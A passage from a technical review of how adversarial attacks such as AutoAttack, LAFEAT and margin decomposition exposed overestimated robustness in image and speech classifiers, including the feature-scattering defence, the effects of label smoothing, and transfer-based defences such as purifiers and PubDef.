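AutoAttack and RayS treat the network as a single function from image to output. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, also attack the features that the network's hidden layers compute. They reasoned that defences tuned to resist PGD protect the final output, and that the hidden layers might be easier to disturb.

The attacker first freezes the defended network and fits a small classifier to the output of each of its residual blocks. Each classifier averages the block's features over the image and passes them through one linear layer, which the attacker trains on the ordinary training set.

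The attack then combines the network's own logits z with the logits u of one hidden-layer classifier:

v = (1 − β) · z/σ(z) + β · u/σ(u), where σ(z) = z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

The attack changes the image to raise the cross-entropy loss of v. The weight β sets how much the hidden layer contributes, and σ is the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. Suppose the network's logits are (5, 3, 1) and those of the hidden-layer classifier are (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), with the first class correct. The leads are 2 and 0.4, and dividing each set by its lead gives (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (2.25, 1.25, 0.25). Both sets now have a lead of 1, so neither dominates the sum. The division also keeps the loss the same when the logits are rescaled, as in DLR.

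If the hidden-layer classifier makes an error, the attack sets that classifier's weight to zero and targets only the original network's output. The attack succeeds only if the original network makes an error. The hidden-layer classifier works somewhat like a proxy model that shares the original network's early layers, except that the attack follows the gradients of the classifier and the network at the same time. In most of the networks that Yu and colleagues tested, the second-to-last residual block was the most useful hidden layer.

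LAFEAT also borrows from earlier attacks. It uses momentum, a step size that shrinks steadily from 2ε to zero, and separate runs towards each wrong class. The standard version tries six values of β, with one untargeted and nine targeted runs of 100 steps for each value. This takes at most 6,000 passes through the network per image, compared with about 8,300 for AutoAttack. A heavier version tries ten values with 1,000 steps per run and takes up to 100,000 passes.

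The standard version lowered feature scattering's measured robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 36.64% to 36.02%, a difference of 62 test images out of 10,000. The heavier version used about 17 times the computation and lowered it to 35.94%, a difference of eight more images. AutoAttack had evidently found most of the adversarial examples that this type of search can find. The 35.94% is still an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

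Across 14 defences, Yu and colleagues found that the hidden-layer classifier improved the attack more than any of its other techniques did. The benefit was much smaller on a network they trained themselves with ordinary seven-step PGD, where the classifier lowered accuracy only from 41.21% to 41.05%.

### Comparison with ordinary adversarial training

The next table adds two standard defences that Yu and colleagues tested: a TRADES network and a PGD-trained network from the public software library Robustness. The PGD column shows results for 100 steps, and the last column shows results for the heavier LAFEAT attack.

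| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering, WRN-28-10 | 89.98% | 69.01% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| PGD training, ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 52.32% | 49.21% | 49.09% |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.94% |

(The AutoAttack column comes from that attack's public results page. The original paper gives 49.25% for the library's network, an insignificant difference.)

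These attacks suggest that some of feature scattering's robustness is real. Zhang and Wang's undefended network scored 0.0% under 20 steps of PGD, while the feature-scattering network classifies about 36% of test images correctly under all the attacks on it in this table. Other defences lost nearly all their reported robustness. For example, prototype conformity loss, a 2019 method that shapes the features of hidden layers, fell from a reported 32.32% to 0.28% under AutoAttack.

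However, feature scattering loses its advantage over ordinary adversarial training under stronger attacks. It leads the library's network by 17 points and TRADES by 13.5 under PGD, but trails them by 12.6 and 16.4 points under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is still three to five points higher, but it is much less robust. Of the images that each network classifies correctly without an attack, feature scattering still classifies 40% correctly under the heavier LAFEAT attack, compared with 56% for the library's network and 62% for TRADES.

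The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the three networks differ in architecture, training schedule and other settings, including feature scattering's strong label smoothing. The TRADES test also used a budget of 0.031, about 1% smaller than 8/255, which slightly favours TRADES.

Architecture is unlikely to explain the deficit, though. Croce and Hein measured 43.21% for an 18-layer ResNet trained with a fast one-step method, so a much smaller network than the WRN-28-10 can do better. Zhang and Wang's own PGD baseline is a closer comparison, because it has the same architecture as their feature-scattering network. It scored 44.8% under 100 steps of PGD. AutoAttack would have to lower that score by more than 8 points to match the feature-scattering network's 36.64%, but it lowered the published figures of the two PGD-trained networks by 3 and 4 points. Nobody in these studies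 ran AutoAttack on the baseline, but the baseline would probably have stayed ahead.

The stronger attacks also weaken the evidence for individual parts of feature scattering. Zhang and Wang found that optimal transport gave 13 points more robustness than one-to-one matching, but they measured both under 20-step PGD, which overstated the full method's robustness by at least 34 points. If it overstated the robustness of one-to-one matching by less, one-to-one matching could be the more robust of the two. The same problem affects the tests of label smoothing and batch size.

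The 2020 and 2021 tests described here did not include Zhang and Wang's SVHN or CIFAR-100 networks. The published figures for those networks under CW-100, 50.8% on SVHN and 30.6% on CIFAR-100, therefore still come from the kind of attack that overstated robustness on CIFAR-10 by 24 points.

### CIFAR-10 after AutoAttack

In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, the most robust CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 had 59.53% accuracy under attack. It used the same WRN-28-10 architecture as feature scattering, and its developers had added unlabelled images to adversarial training. Its clean accuracy of 89.69% was almost as high as feature scattering's, and its accuracy under attack was 23 points higher.

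By April 2021, the best network in Yu and colleagues' tests scored 60.04% under AutoAttack and 59.94% under LAFEAT. It combined extra unlabelled data with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The best networks without extra data or pre-training scored between 53% and 54%. At least among these networks, much of the progress beyond TRADES had therefore come from more data. These figures do not show the current record.

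AutoAttack also became a common way to compare defences. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench included more than 120 defended models. For each one, it listed the accuracy under AutoAttack, which lets readers compare models under the same test. It also listed the lowest accuracy that any known attack had reached, which is the tightest known upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, showed that a computer search could put together a stronger set of attacks. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack that fools the network on the most new images per extra step. It can therefore add an attack that is weak by itself but succeeds where the others fail. Suppose attack A fools a network on 40 of 100 images in 10 steps, attack B on 54 in 20 steps,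 and attack C on 15 in 10 steps. AutoAE picks A first, at four images per step. If B would then add 18 new images and C would add 12, it picks C next, because C adds 1.2 new images per step and B only 0.9.

Liu and colleagues used adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks to build one set of attacks for ℓ∞ budgets and another for ℓ₂ budgets, which limit the overall length of the perturbation. They then applied the attacks unchanged to 45 leading RobustBench models. The attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack and an earlier automated method on all but one model, and for 29 models they found a lower accuracy than any previously known. AutoAttack's figures were therefore still upper bounds on robust accuracy, even for the leaderboard's best networks.

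## Why the first white-box tests gave too high a figure

In 2019 the feature-scattering network scored 60.6% under its strongest published white-box attack, but the attacks of 2020 and 2021 lowered that to about 36%. The way PGD's usual loss behaves on a network trained with strongly smoothed labels explains part of the drop, but not all of it, because networks trained with label smoothing alone fail in a different way.

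### The gradient of the cross-entropy loss

If pᵢ is the probability that the network gives class i, the cross-entropy loss for true class y is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and Croce and Hein give its gradient with respect to the image x as

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

An attack that follows this gradient lowers the true class's logit with weight 1 − p_y and raises the logit of each other class i with weight pᵢ. The other classes' weights also add up to 1 − p_y, so the attack's relative emphasis on each of them depends only on how that total is split among them.

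Suppose an ordinary network gives 0.9 to the true class, 0.09 to one rival and 0.01 to the other eight together. The weights are 0.1 on the true class and 0.09 on the main rival, so the gradient points roughly towards the boundary between those two. Now take a network trained with smoothing of 0.5 whose outputs match its training targets, with 0.5 on the true class and about 0.056 on each of the other nine. The gradient becomes

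∇ₓL ≈ −0.5 ∇ₓz_y + 0.056 Σ over i ≠ y of ∇ₓzᵢ

The true class has nine times the weight of any rival. The attack mostly lowers the true logit and hardly favours any one rival, although an error requires only one rival to overtake the true class.

With these probabilities, the true class's logit is about 2.2 higher than that of any other class. The table compares two changes an attack might be able to make.

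| Change | True logit | One rival | Other eight | Cross-entropy loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | correct |
| Lower the true logit by 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.70 | correct |
| Raise one rival by 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.10 | wrong |

PGD on cross-entropy would produce a change that gives a higher loss but no error rather than one that gives a lower loss and an error. With ten classes, the loss can be as high as 2.30 on a correctly classified image and as low as 0.69 on a misclassified one. A smoothed network's clean images already have losses at the bottom of this overlap, so raising their loss doesn't necessarily cause an error.

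The margin loss, which CW attacks use, gives the true class and the highest rival equal weight. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) points out that this loss equals the sum of two cross-entropy objectives, one pushing the image away from the true class and one pulling it towards the highest rival. The paper proposes using the difference between the two classes' probabilities instead of the difference between their logits. The gradient of the new loss weights the two objectives by p_y and the rival's probability. In the smoothed example these weights are 0.5 and 0.056, so an attack using the new loss would also start out much like one using ordinary cross-entropy.

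The margin loss would lead to the right change in the table, yet Zhang and Wang still measured 60.6% with it. One likely reason is that the highest-scoring wrong class may be a poor target when all nine have almost the same score, which would explain why trying every wrong class works better.

### When one term dominates

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) give another reason in *Imbalanced Gradients*. The margin loss is the sum of two terms, z_max, the largest logit among the wrong classes, and −z_y, the negated logit of the true class. If one term's gradient is much larger than the other's, it determines the direction of the attack, even where the smaller gradient points to an adversarial example. They call this imbalanced gradients.

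Their illustration has two classes and a single input value, which an attack can move from 0 to anywhere between −2 and 2. The logit values used here are invented. At 0, the true class's logit is 3 and the other class's is 1. As the input moves right, the true class's logit falls quickly at first but levels off at 2, while the other class's drops to 0.5. As the input moves left, the true class's logit rises slowly to 3.5, but the other class's rises to 4. Only the left end is an adversarial example. At the starting point, the true class's logit changes faster than the other class's, so an attack using the margin loss moves right and gets stuck there. An attack that only tried to raise the other class's logit would move left and succeed, even though the true class's logit also rises in that direction.

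To measure imbalance on real images, Ma and colleagues look at the input values where the gradients of the two terms have opposite signs. They group these values by which term has the larger gradient, add up the size of the net gradient in each group, and divide the larger total by the smaller. If −z_y has the larger gradient on two values, with net gradients of size 2 and 4, and z_max has the larger gradient on one, with a net gradient of size 3, the ratio is 6/3 = 2. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, some defended networks had much higher ratios than either an undefended or a PGD-trained network. But the ratio doesn't rank defences by robustness, and it can change during an attack.

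A more direct test was to run 20-step PGD on each term alone. Against the PGD-trained network, either term was less effective than the full margin loss, as expected from an attack with less information. Against feature scattering and three other defences, raising z_max alone was more effective than the full margin loss. On these networks, lowering z_y alone was about as effective as cross-entropy, which fits the nine-to-one weighting above.

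### The margin decomposition attack

Ma and colleagues built an attack that handles the two terms separately before combining them. For a run of 100 steps:

1. It starts from a random point in the cube.
2. For 20 steps, it follows one term alone, alternating between z_max and −z_y from one restart to the next.
3. For the remaining 80 steps, it follows the full margin loss, z_max − z_y.

In each stage the step size starts at 2ε, or 16, and shrinks smoothly towards zero. The attack keeps the image with the highest loss. A targeted version replaces z_max with the logit of one wrong class at a time. An ensemble combines both versions with two attacks from AutoAttack, APGD on cross-entropy and FAB.

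The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Bilateral adversarial training perturbs labels as well as images, and sensible adversarial training stops perturbing a training image once its loss passes a threshold.

| Defence | PGD | Margin decomposition | Targeted version | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.72% | 36.25% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 37.54% | 36.55% |
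| Bilateral | 61.20% | 39.39% | 37.03% | 36.48% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.87% | 33.84% |
| PGD training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.49% | 44.45% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.74% | 52.51% | 52.51% |

The untargeted attack lowers the first four figures by 21 to 28 points, but it lowers those of PGD training and TRADES by only 0.6 and 2.2 points. On feature scattering, the ensemble finds adversarial examples for 0.4% more of the test images than AutoAttack did in the same tests. The PGD column is a safer baseline than some of the other columns Ma and colleagues report. Their CW attack left feature scattering with 69.56% accuracy, nine points above Zhang and Wang's result with 100 steps, so their version of the attack was probably weak.

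Running PGD with more steps and restarts on the old loss didn't lower accuracy much. With 400 steps and 100 restarts, accuracy on 1,000 images was still 64.1%. Changing the loss helped even SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from queries instead of using the network's own. Its success rate on feature scattering rose from 28.2% to 45.6% with the two-stage losses.

Ma and colleagues also ran the five checks for masked gradients from Athalye and colleagues, and feature scattering passed all of them. PGD beat FGSM, an unlimited budget gave 100% success, and neither transferred images nor SPSA did better than PGD. But the result depends on which black-box attack is used. Square Attack and RayS both beat white-box cross-entropy attacks on this network, and a black-box attack beating a white-box one is one of the five warning signs.

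### Label smoothing without adversarial training

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on clean images only, with smoothed labels. If α is the smoothing factor, K the number of classes and Mᵢ the true class's lead over class i in logits, they write the training loss as

L = (α/K) Σ over i ≠ y of Mᵢ + log(1 + Σ over i ≠ y of exp(−Mᵢ))

The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which always rewards a larger lead. The first penalises large leads, so training balances the two. In their formula the true class keeps a share of the smoothed probability, so α = 0.5 gives targets of 0.55 and 0.05, and the best lead is log(0.55/0.05) ≈ 2.4. The observed logits ran from about −0.3 to 2.2, close to this prediction, compared with −5 to 15 for ordinary labels.

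Smoothing had a marked effect against PGD once the factor exceeded 0.3. It worked best at 0.9, which Fu and colleagues used for the remaining tests. At that factor, the target probability is only 0.19 for the true class and 0.09 for each of the others. The table compares this network with two adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, WRN-34-10.

| White-box attack | Smoothing only | PGD training | TRADES |
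|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% | 84.92% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| PGD on the margin loss, 20 steps | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| PGD towards different classes, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| Diversified starts, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

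Under ordinary PGD, the network that was never trained on adversarial examples looks the most robust of the three. The last attack starts by pushing the logits in random directions to get varied starting points, and it reduces accuracy to almost nothing. PGD became weaker with more steps because Fu and colleagues halved the step size when they doubled the number of steps.

Transfer attacks also exposed the weakness. Adversarial images made with PGD on an undefended network reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15%, while the PGD-trained network's accuracy was still 85.15%. The smoothed network's own gradients were much less useful for finding its adversarial examples than a proxy's gradients.

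Fu and colleagues think imbalanced gradients are too broad an explanation. They object that Ma and colleagues, in an early version of their paper, blamed label smoothing without explaining how it causes the imbalance. In Fu and colleagues' tests, changing the starting point helped the attack most, followed by taking larger steps. Changing the loss helped least, and replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

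The later version of *Imbalanced Gradients* offers a mechanism in which smoothing trains the logits of all the wrong classes towards the same value, which flattens them around the image and leaves −z_y as the dominant term. That also explains why using the margin loss alone changes so little, since it still contains that term. But the objection about starting points is reasonable, because the margin decomposition attack changes the starting point, the step size and the loss together, and Ma and colleagues describe its first stage as a way to find a better start. Its success therefore doesn't show that imbalance is the only problem. Fu and colleagues say they haven't found out why smoothing changes the network in this way.

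### The loss and the step size

Croce and Hein's results for individual attacks show the separate effects of two of these factors on the feature-scattering network. Every attack in the table is plain PGD with 100 steps and five restarts. Step sizes are on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Loss | Feature scattering, step 0.8 | Feature scattering, step 16 | PGD training, step 0.8 | PGD training, step 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
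| Cross-entropy | 67.38% | 57.31% | 44.93% | 46.46% |
| Margin | 55.98% | 48.59% | 45.98% | 47.47% |
| DLR | 55.69% | 46.57% | 46.49% | 48.13% |

For the network trained with feature scattering, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss at the small step size lowers accuracy by 11 points. Keeping cross-entropy but taking larger steps lowers it by 10, and making both changes lowers it by 19. For the PGD-trained network, both changes make the attack slightly weaker.

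Steps of 16 put every value with a nonzero gradient on a face of the cube, so the attack jumps from corner to corner. Croce and Hein compare it to an informed random search. The attack's success suggests that the gradients close to the clean image are misleading, apart from any problem with the loss. APGD shrinks its steps, which may be why it gained less with cross-entropy.

### Smoothing and confidence in later work

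A little label smoothing may help in some settings. *DeepTrust* (2025) found that smoothing factors of 0.1 and 0.2 made an Android malware detector more robust to the evasion attacks tested, while high factors made it less robust. However, the paper smoothed labels towards another model's predictions, so the targets for the wrong class carried information that uniform smoothing lacks.

A white-box test can also fail when the classifier is too confident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers for voting data whose outputs were often exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. In two of its architectures the gradients rounded to zero, and a modified DLR loss avoided the problem. Label smoothing prevents this failure by keeping the logits small, but it also evens out the scores of the wrong classes, which makes the test fail in a different way.

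*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) still lists weak attacks, masked gradients and badly chosen attack settings as reasons tests overestimate robustness. Its method examines how comparisons between models change as the attack budget grows.

### Smoothing, one-step training or scattering

To isolate the effect of smoothing, Ma and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 networks with and without it, on clean images and on PGD examples. The table compares their results with those for feature scattering and for the smoothed network of Fu and colleagues. Margin decomposition is the stronger attack in every row except the one with smoothing of 0.9, where the attack with diversified starts is stronger.

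| Training examples | Smoothing | PGD | Stronger attack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 |
| Clean images | 0.5 | 10.86% | 0.00% | 10.9 |
| Clean images | 0.9 | 74.83% | 0.15% | 74.7 |
| PGD examples | 0 | 45.32% | 44.70% | 0.6 |
| PGD examples | 0.5 | 51.15% | 44.54% | 6.6 |
| Feature scattering | 0.5 | 69.35% | 42.16% | 27.2 |

Label smoothing can raise the PGD figure without adding robustness. With PGD training, it added almost six points under PGD and none under the stronger attack. Lighter smoothing has less effect. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) used smoothing factors of up to 0.4 in the PGD training of an 18-layer ResNet, and accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD changed by less than one point with either loss. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), smoothing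 only the labels of extra unlabelled images reduced robustness.

With the same smoothing of 0.5, the overestimate is much larger for feature scattering than for the other two kinds of training. Ma and colleagues suggest that PGD examples partly counteract smoothing, because they push each image towards particular wrong classes and so keep the scores of the wrong classes from becoming equal. Feature scattering takes one step and doesn't aim at a wrong class, so it may counteract smoothing less. The overestimate would then depend on smoothing and the training perturbation together, and no single share of it could be attributed to smoothing.

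One-step training alone doesn't always produce a large overestimate. The fast one-step ResNet that Croce and Hein tested scored only 2.7 points lower under all of AutoAttack than under APGD on cross-entropy. A large overestimate can also occur without smoothing. Sensible adversarial training shows a 21-point difference, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its loss threshold.

The 2019 ablations are weak evidence that the scattering objective contributes to the overestimate. All the variants used one attack step and smoothing of 0.5, and the gap between PGD-100 and CW-100 accuracy was 4.2 points for the label-guided attack, 5.4 for one-to-one matching and 8.0 for optimal transport. But the CW figures are too high as well, so these gaps can't measure the overestimate. The overestimate for adversarial interpolation is as large as for feature scattering, so an overestimate of this size doesn't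 require optimal transport.

Smoothing alone doesn't reproduce feature scattering's behaviour. APGD on cross-entropy eliminated nearly all of the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' smoothed network, but left feature scattering at 64.42%. PGD images transferred from an undefended network also made the smoothed network's accuracy collapse, while feature scattering kept about 89%. Fu and colleagues used stronger smoothing, so the comparison isn't exact, but feature scattering evidently has some robustness that doesn't come from smoothing.

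The most useful missing result is an AutoAttack test of feature scattering without smoothing. Zhang and Wang's 35.3% for such a network is only an upper bound. If AutoAttack lowered it by a point or two, smoothing would have added almost nothing to the roughly 36% that survives in the published network, whereas a drop to 10% would mean that most of that robustness depends on smoothing. Croce and Hein tested only the smoothed network, and Zhang and Wang's ablations predate AutoAttack, so the share of the overestimate due to scattering is unknown. Measuring it would require running AutoAttack on at least four networks, two trained on label-guided examples and two on scattered ones, with smoothing used for one network in each pair.

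## 2020 to 2026: feature attacks through a proxy, and defences against transfer

Ensemble adversarial training uses labels to compute perturbations on frozen networks, while feature scattering computes them without labels on the network being trained. Since 2020, several groups have developed methods that fall between these two. Some distorted a frozen network's features without using labels, some combined the scattering distance with losses that use labels, and some trained models to resist only the attacks that an outsider could craft using public models.

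### Distorting a frozen network's features

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network, called a purifier, to clean each image before it reaches the classifier. The purifier's training images come from an attack on a third network, a VGG image classifier with fixed weights that had already learned from ImageNet. If F(x) is the output of one of its hidden layers, the attack looks for the permitted image x′ that maximises

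Δ(x, x′) = average of |F(x) − F(x′)| over all entries of F

The attack uses neither labels nor the network the purifier will protect. Like feature scattering, it must start with a random shift, because Δ is zero at the clean image. It then takes signed gradient steps inside the cube, as PGD does. Unlike feature scattering, it compares each image only with its own perturbed version and uses a hidden layer instead of the logits.

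Naseer and colleagues tried several layers of three networks and found that perturbations made using the third layer in VGG's third block transferred best. They suggest that earlier layers capture only simple patterns and that later ones are too specific to the classes VGG learned.

The purifier P learns by minimising

Δ(x, P(x′)) + 0.01 · ‖P(x′) − x‖₂ + 0.005 · C

The first term moves the purified image's features closer to those of the clean image, and the second does the same for the pixels. C comes from a critic network trained to distinguish purified images from clean ones, which pushes the purifier to restore fine texture. Training used 25,000 unlabelled photographs.

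The perturbed image x′ depends on VGG's weights but not on the purifier's, so the purifier can't lower its loss by weakening the attack. This rules out the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. For the same reason, the purifier never trains on perturbations aimed at itself.

### The purifier under attack

Naseer and colleagues placed the purifier in front of the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 and ran transfer attacks at ε = 16. The table gives the attacks' success rates, so lower is better. "Best other" is the lowest rate among seven other defences that process the input, such as JPEG compression. The stronger attack is iterative, uses momentum, and varies the image's size and position so that the perturbation depends less on the source network.

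| Source of the attack | FGSM, best other | FGSM, purifier | Stronger attack, best other | Stronger attack, purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 2.1% | 3.2% | 36.8% | 11.0% |
| Inception v4 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 39.0% | 12.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 3.9% | 3.5% | 55.7% | 20.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.6% | 3.4% | 50.4% | 17.8% |
| All four jointly | 4.9% | 3.7% | 74.5% | 31.9% |

Against FGSM, the purifier does about as well as the best earlier defence, a denoising network. It does slightly worse on two sources and slightly better on the other three. Against the stronger attack, it cuts the success rate by more than half for every source. Training it on distorted features contributed to this. A purifier trained on random noise didn't stop the stronger attack, and one trained on FGSM examples performed between the two.

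Since the purifier needs no labels, it can also protect models for other tasks. When placed in front of the object detector Mask R-CNN, it raised the detection score under one transferred attack from 8.1 to 50.3 but lowered the score on clean images from 59.9 to 54.4.

Naseer and colleagues then gave the attacker the purifier's training data and method, but not its weights. The attacker trained their own purifier, attached it to a ResNet-152, and attacked the pair. The success rate against the defended Inception ResNet v2 was 16.1% or 18.8%, depending on the attacker's purifier. Attacking ResNet-152 alone, ignoring the defence, succeeded 17.8% of the time, so either knowing the data and method helps little or this attack uses that knowledge poorly.

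In a white-box test in the paper's supplement, Naseer and colleagues added a random step before purification to protect a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, again at ε = 16. Accuracy under attack was 63.0%, compared with 0.7% without the purifier and 55.7% for feature denoising, a form of adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 73.5% in this test, although they write that their approach doesn't reduce it.

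The 63.0% is a loose upper bound. The attack was PGD with ten steps towards a randomly chosen class, and pushing an image into one particular class out of a thousand is much harder than causing any error. The attack also used an approximation that Athalye and colleagues had designed for defences without usable gradients. The purifier is an ordinary network, so an attacker could compute its exact gradient and average it over several random steps to remove the effect of the randomness. Feature scattering's figure fell far under better attacks, so this one also needs to be tested against better attacks before anyone relies on it.

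### Feature similarity within an image

In *FSPGD*, Park, Park and Shin (2025) proposed another label-free attack on a proxy's hidden layer, this one for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The external part of its two-part objective lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features at each location in the image. In feature scattering's terms, this is the cosine cost with a fixed one-to-one matching, applied to locations instead of images.

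The internal part selects pairs of locations within the same image whose clean features have a cosine similarity above 0.5, such as two cars in different parts of a street. It then tries to make their perturbed features less alike. Like the transport plan, this part uses relations between samples, but the samples all come from one image.

At step t of T, the attack maximises

(t/T) · external + (1 − t/T) · internal

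so it begins by separating similar regions and ends by moving every region away from its clean features. In Park and colleagues' ablation, the external part worked well alone and the internal part did not. Adding the two with fixed equal weights was no better than the external part alone, and only the gradual shift from one to the other improved on it.

Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by the area of their union, then averages over the classes. On clean Pascal VOC photographs, a DeepLabv3 network with a 101-layer encoder scored 82.9. Adversarial examples made at ε = 8 on a different network, PSPNet with 50 layers, lowered this to 59.4 with PGD, 35.3 with the best of the other attacks tested, and 16.8 with FSPGD. Several of the other attacks do more damage than FSPGD on the proxy itself;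 FSPGD fits the proxy less closely and transfers better.

Park and colleagues also used these examples for adversarial training. The table shows scores for two networks under attacks transferred from a 101-layer PSPNet. SegPGD is a version of PGD for segmentation.

| Network and attack | Trained on PGD | Trained on SegPGD | Trained on FSPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet-50, PGD | 39.7 | 41.9 | 55.4 |
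| PSPNet-50, FSPGD | 23.9 | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| DeepLabv3-50, PGD | 33.9 | 38.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepLabv3-50, FSPGD | 17.7 | 25.9 | 53.6 |

Networks trained on feature-similarity examples beat the next best method by 13 to 17 points even against PGD, which wasn't used in their training. This is encouraging for training on label-free feature attacks. But the comparison includes no clean scores for the trained networks and no white-box attacks. The scores in the last column hardly vary, which could mean that the networks resist these attacks or that their clean scores are also not far above 55. Ordinary training gives the same two networks clean scores of about 80, so training on feature-similarity examples could lower clean performance a lot.

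### Scattering combined with label-guided losses

Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, kept the scattering distance but also used labels in the attack. They trained a network to identify which of 251 people is speaking, using 100 hours of read English speech from Librispeech. They used 90% of each speaker's recordings for training and 10% for testing. The attack changes the sound wave by at most 0.002 at each point, which leaves the speech about a thousand times as powerful as the perturbation.

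The hybrid attack maximises the sum of three terms with equal weights:

cross-entropy + D + margin

D is the optimal transport distance between the logits of the clean and perturbed batches, computed with the same Sinkhorn setting of 0.01 as Zhang and Wang. The margin term rises as the true speaker's lead over the highest-scoring other speaker shrinks, and stops rising once the other speaker leads by 50. The attack takes ten steps, and the network then trains on both clean and perturbed recordings.

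The table gives white-box accuracy under 40 steps of three attacks. The scattering attack raises only D.

| Training | Clean | PGD | CW | Scattering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings only | 99.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 97.64% | 9.59% | 12.37% | 77.50% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 97.30% | 75.55% | 75.34% | 96.35% |
| Feature scattering, 10 steps | 96.12% | 53.19% | 32.54% | 96.47% |
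| Hybrid, 10 steps | 97.68% | 78.84% | 78.52% | 96.67% |

In Pal and colleagues' speech experiments, feature scattering alone does much worse than PGD training, the reverse of the 2019 result on images. Its accuracy is also 21 points lower under attacks that use the CW loss than under attacks that use cross-entropy, while the other trained networks show almost no such gap. Zhang and Wang's network had an 8-point gap on CIFAR-10, but their method combined one attack step with strong label smoothing. Pal and colleagues used ten steps, define cross-entropy with ordinary labels, and don't mention smoothing. If they trained their scattering network with those labels, a large gap can occur without one-step attacks or smoothing. Speech with 251 classes may behave differently from small photographs with ten, but this is the best evidence so far that scattering itself contributes to the overestimate.

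Pal and colleagues attribute the weak result to the lack of labels. Scattering pushes a recording towards an unspecified other speaker and does not directly train the network to widen the margin between speakers.

The last column of the table supports them. The scattering attack reduces the undefended network's accuracy to zero, but it lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only one point, while PGD lowers it by 22. Once a network has some robustness, changing the angle of its logits as much as possible evidently isn't a good way to cause errors, so a network that trains on such perturbations is soon training on easy examples.

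Scattering helps as one part of the attack, but the improvement is small. In the ablation, training on scattering alone gave the lowest accuracy under both ten-step PGD and ten-step CW. Adding it to cross-entropy raised accuracy under both attacks, and adding it to the margin term also raised accuracy. Cross-entropy with scattering did better than cross-entropy with the margin term. The full hybrid beats PGD training by 2.9 points under ten-step PGD and 2.7 under ten-step CW, but those gains come from both scattering and the margin term.

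PGD training and the hybrid both kept accuracy above 96% on examples made on the undefended network or on the scattering-trained one, so the transfer tests don't distinguish the two methods. Pal and colleagues take these results, along with two other standard checks, as evidence against gradient masking, but networks have passed such checks before and still failed under better attacks. Accuracy did stay fairly stable from 10 to 100 steps of PGD, and the PGD and CW figures agree closely, which is a better sign than feature scattering showed on CIFAR-10.

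### Defending only against public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue in *PubDef* that white-box robustness lowers clean accuracy too much for most real systems, whose owners can keep the weights secret. They instead defend against a weaker attacker, who can download any public model for the same task and use it as a proxy. This attacker can't train or fine-tune a model, or send the target the many queries that a query-only attack needs. The paper leaves query-only attacks to other measures, such as limits on the number of queries.

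The attacker then chooses from a finite set of pairs, each made up of one public model and one attack algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the contest as a game. Suppose there are two public models, and the defender has trained one network against each. Each network keeps 95% accuracy on examples from its own proxy and 45% on examples from the other. A defender who picks a network at random for each input averages 70%, whichever public model the attacker uses. In their version with four public models and four defending networks, the best random mixture gave 73.0%.

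Training one network on all the proxies works far better. It minimises

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(θ, xᵢ′, y) ]

where xᵢ′ is the example from the i-th combination of proxy and algorithm, and πᵢ is the weight on that combination. With equal weights, a single network kept 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% accuracy against the four attacks. In practice, choosing one combination at random for each training step works about as well as computing the whole sum. As in ensemble adversarial training, the examples don't depend on θ.

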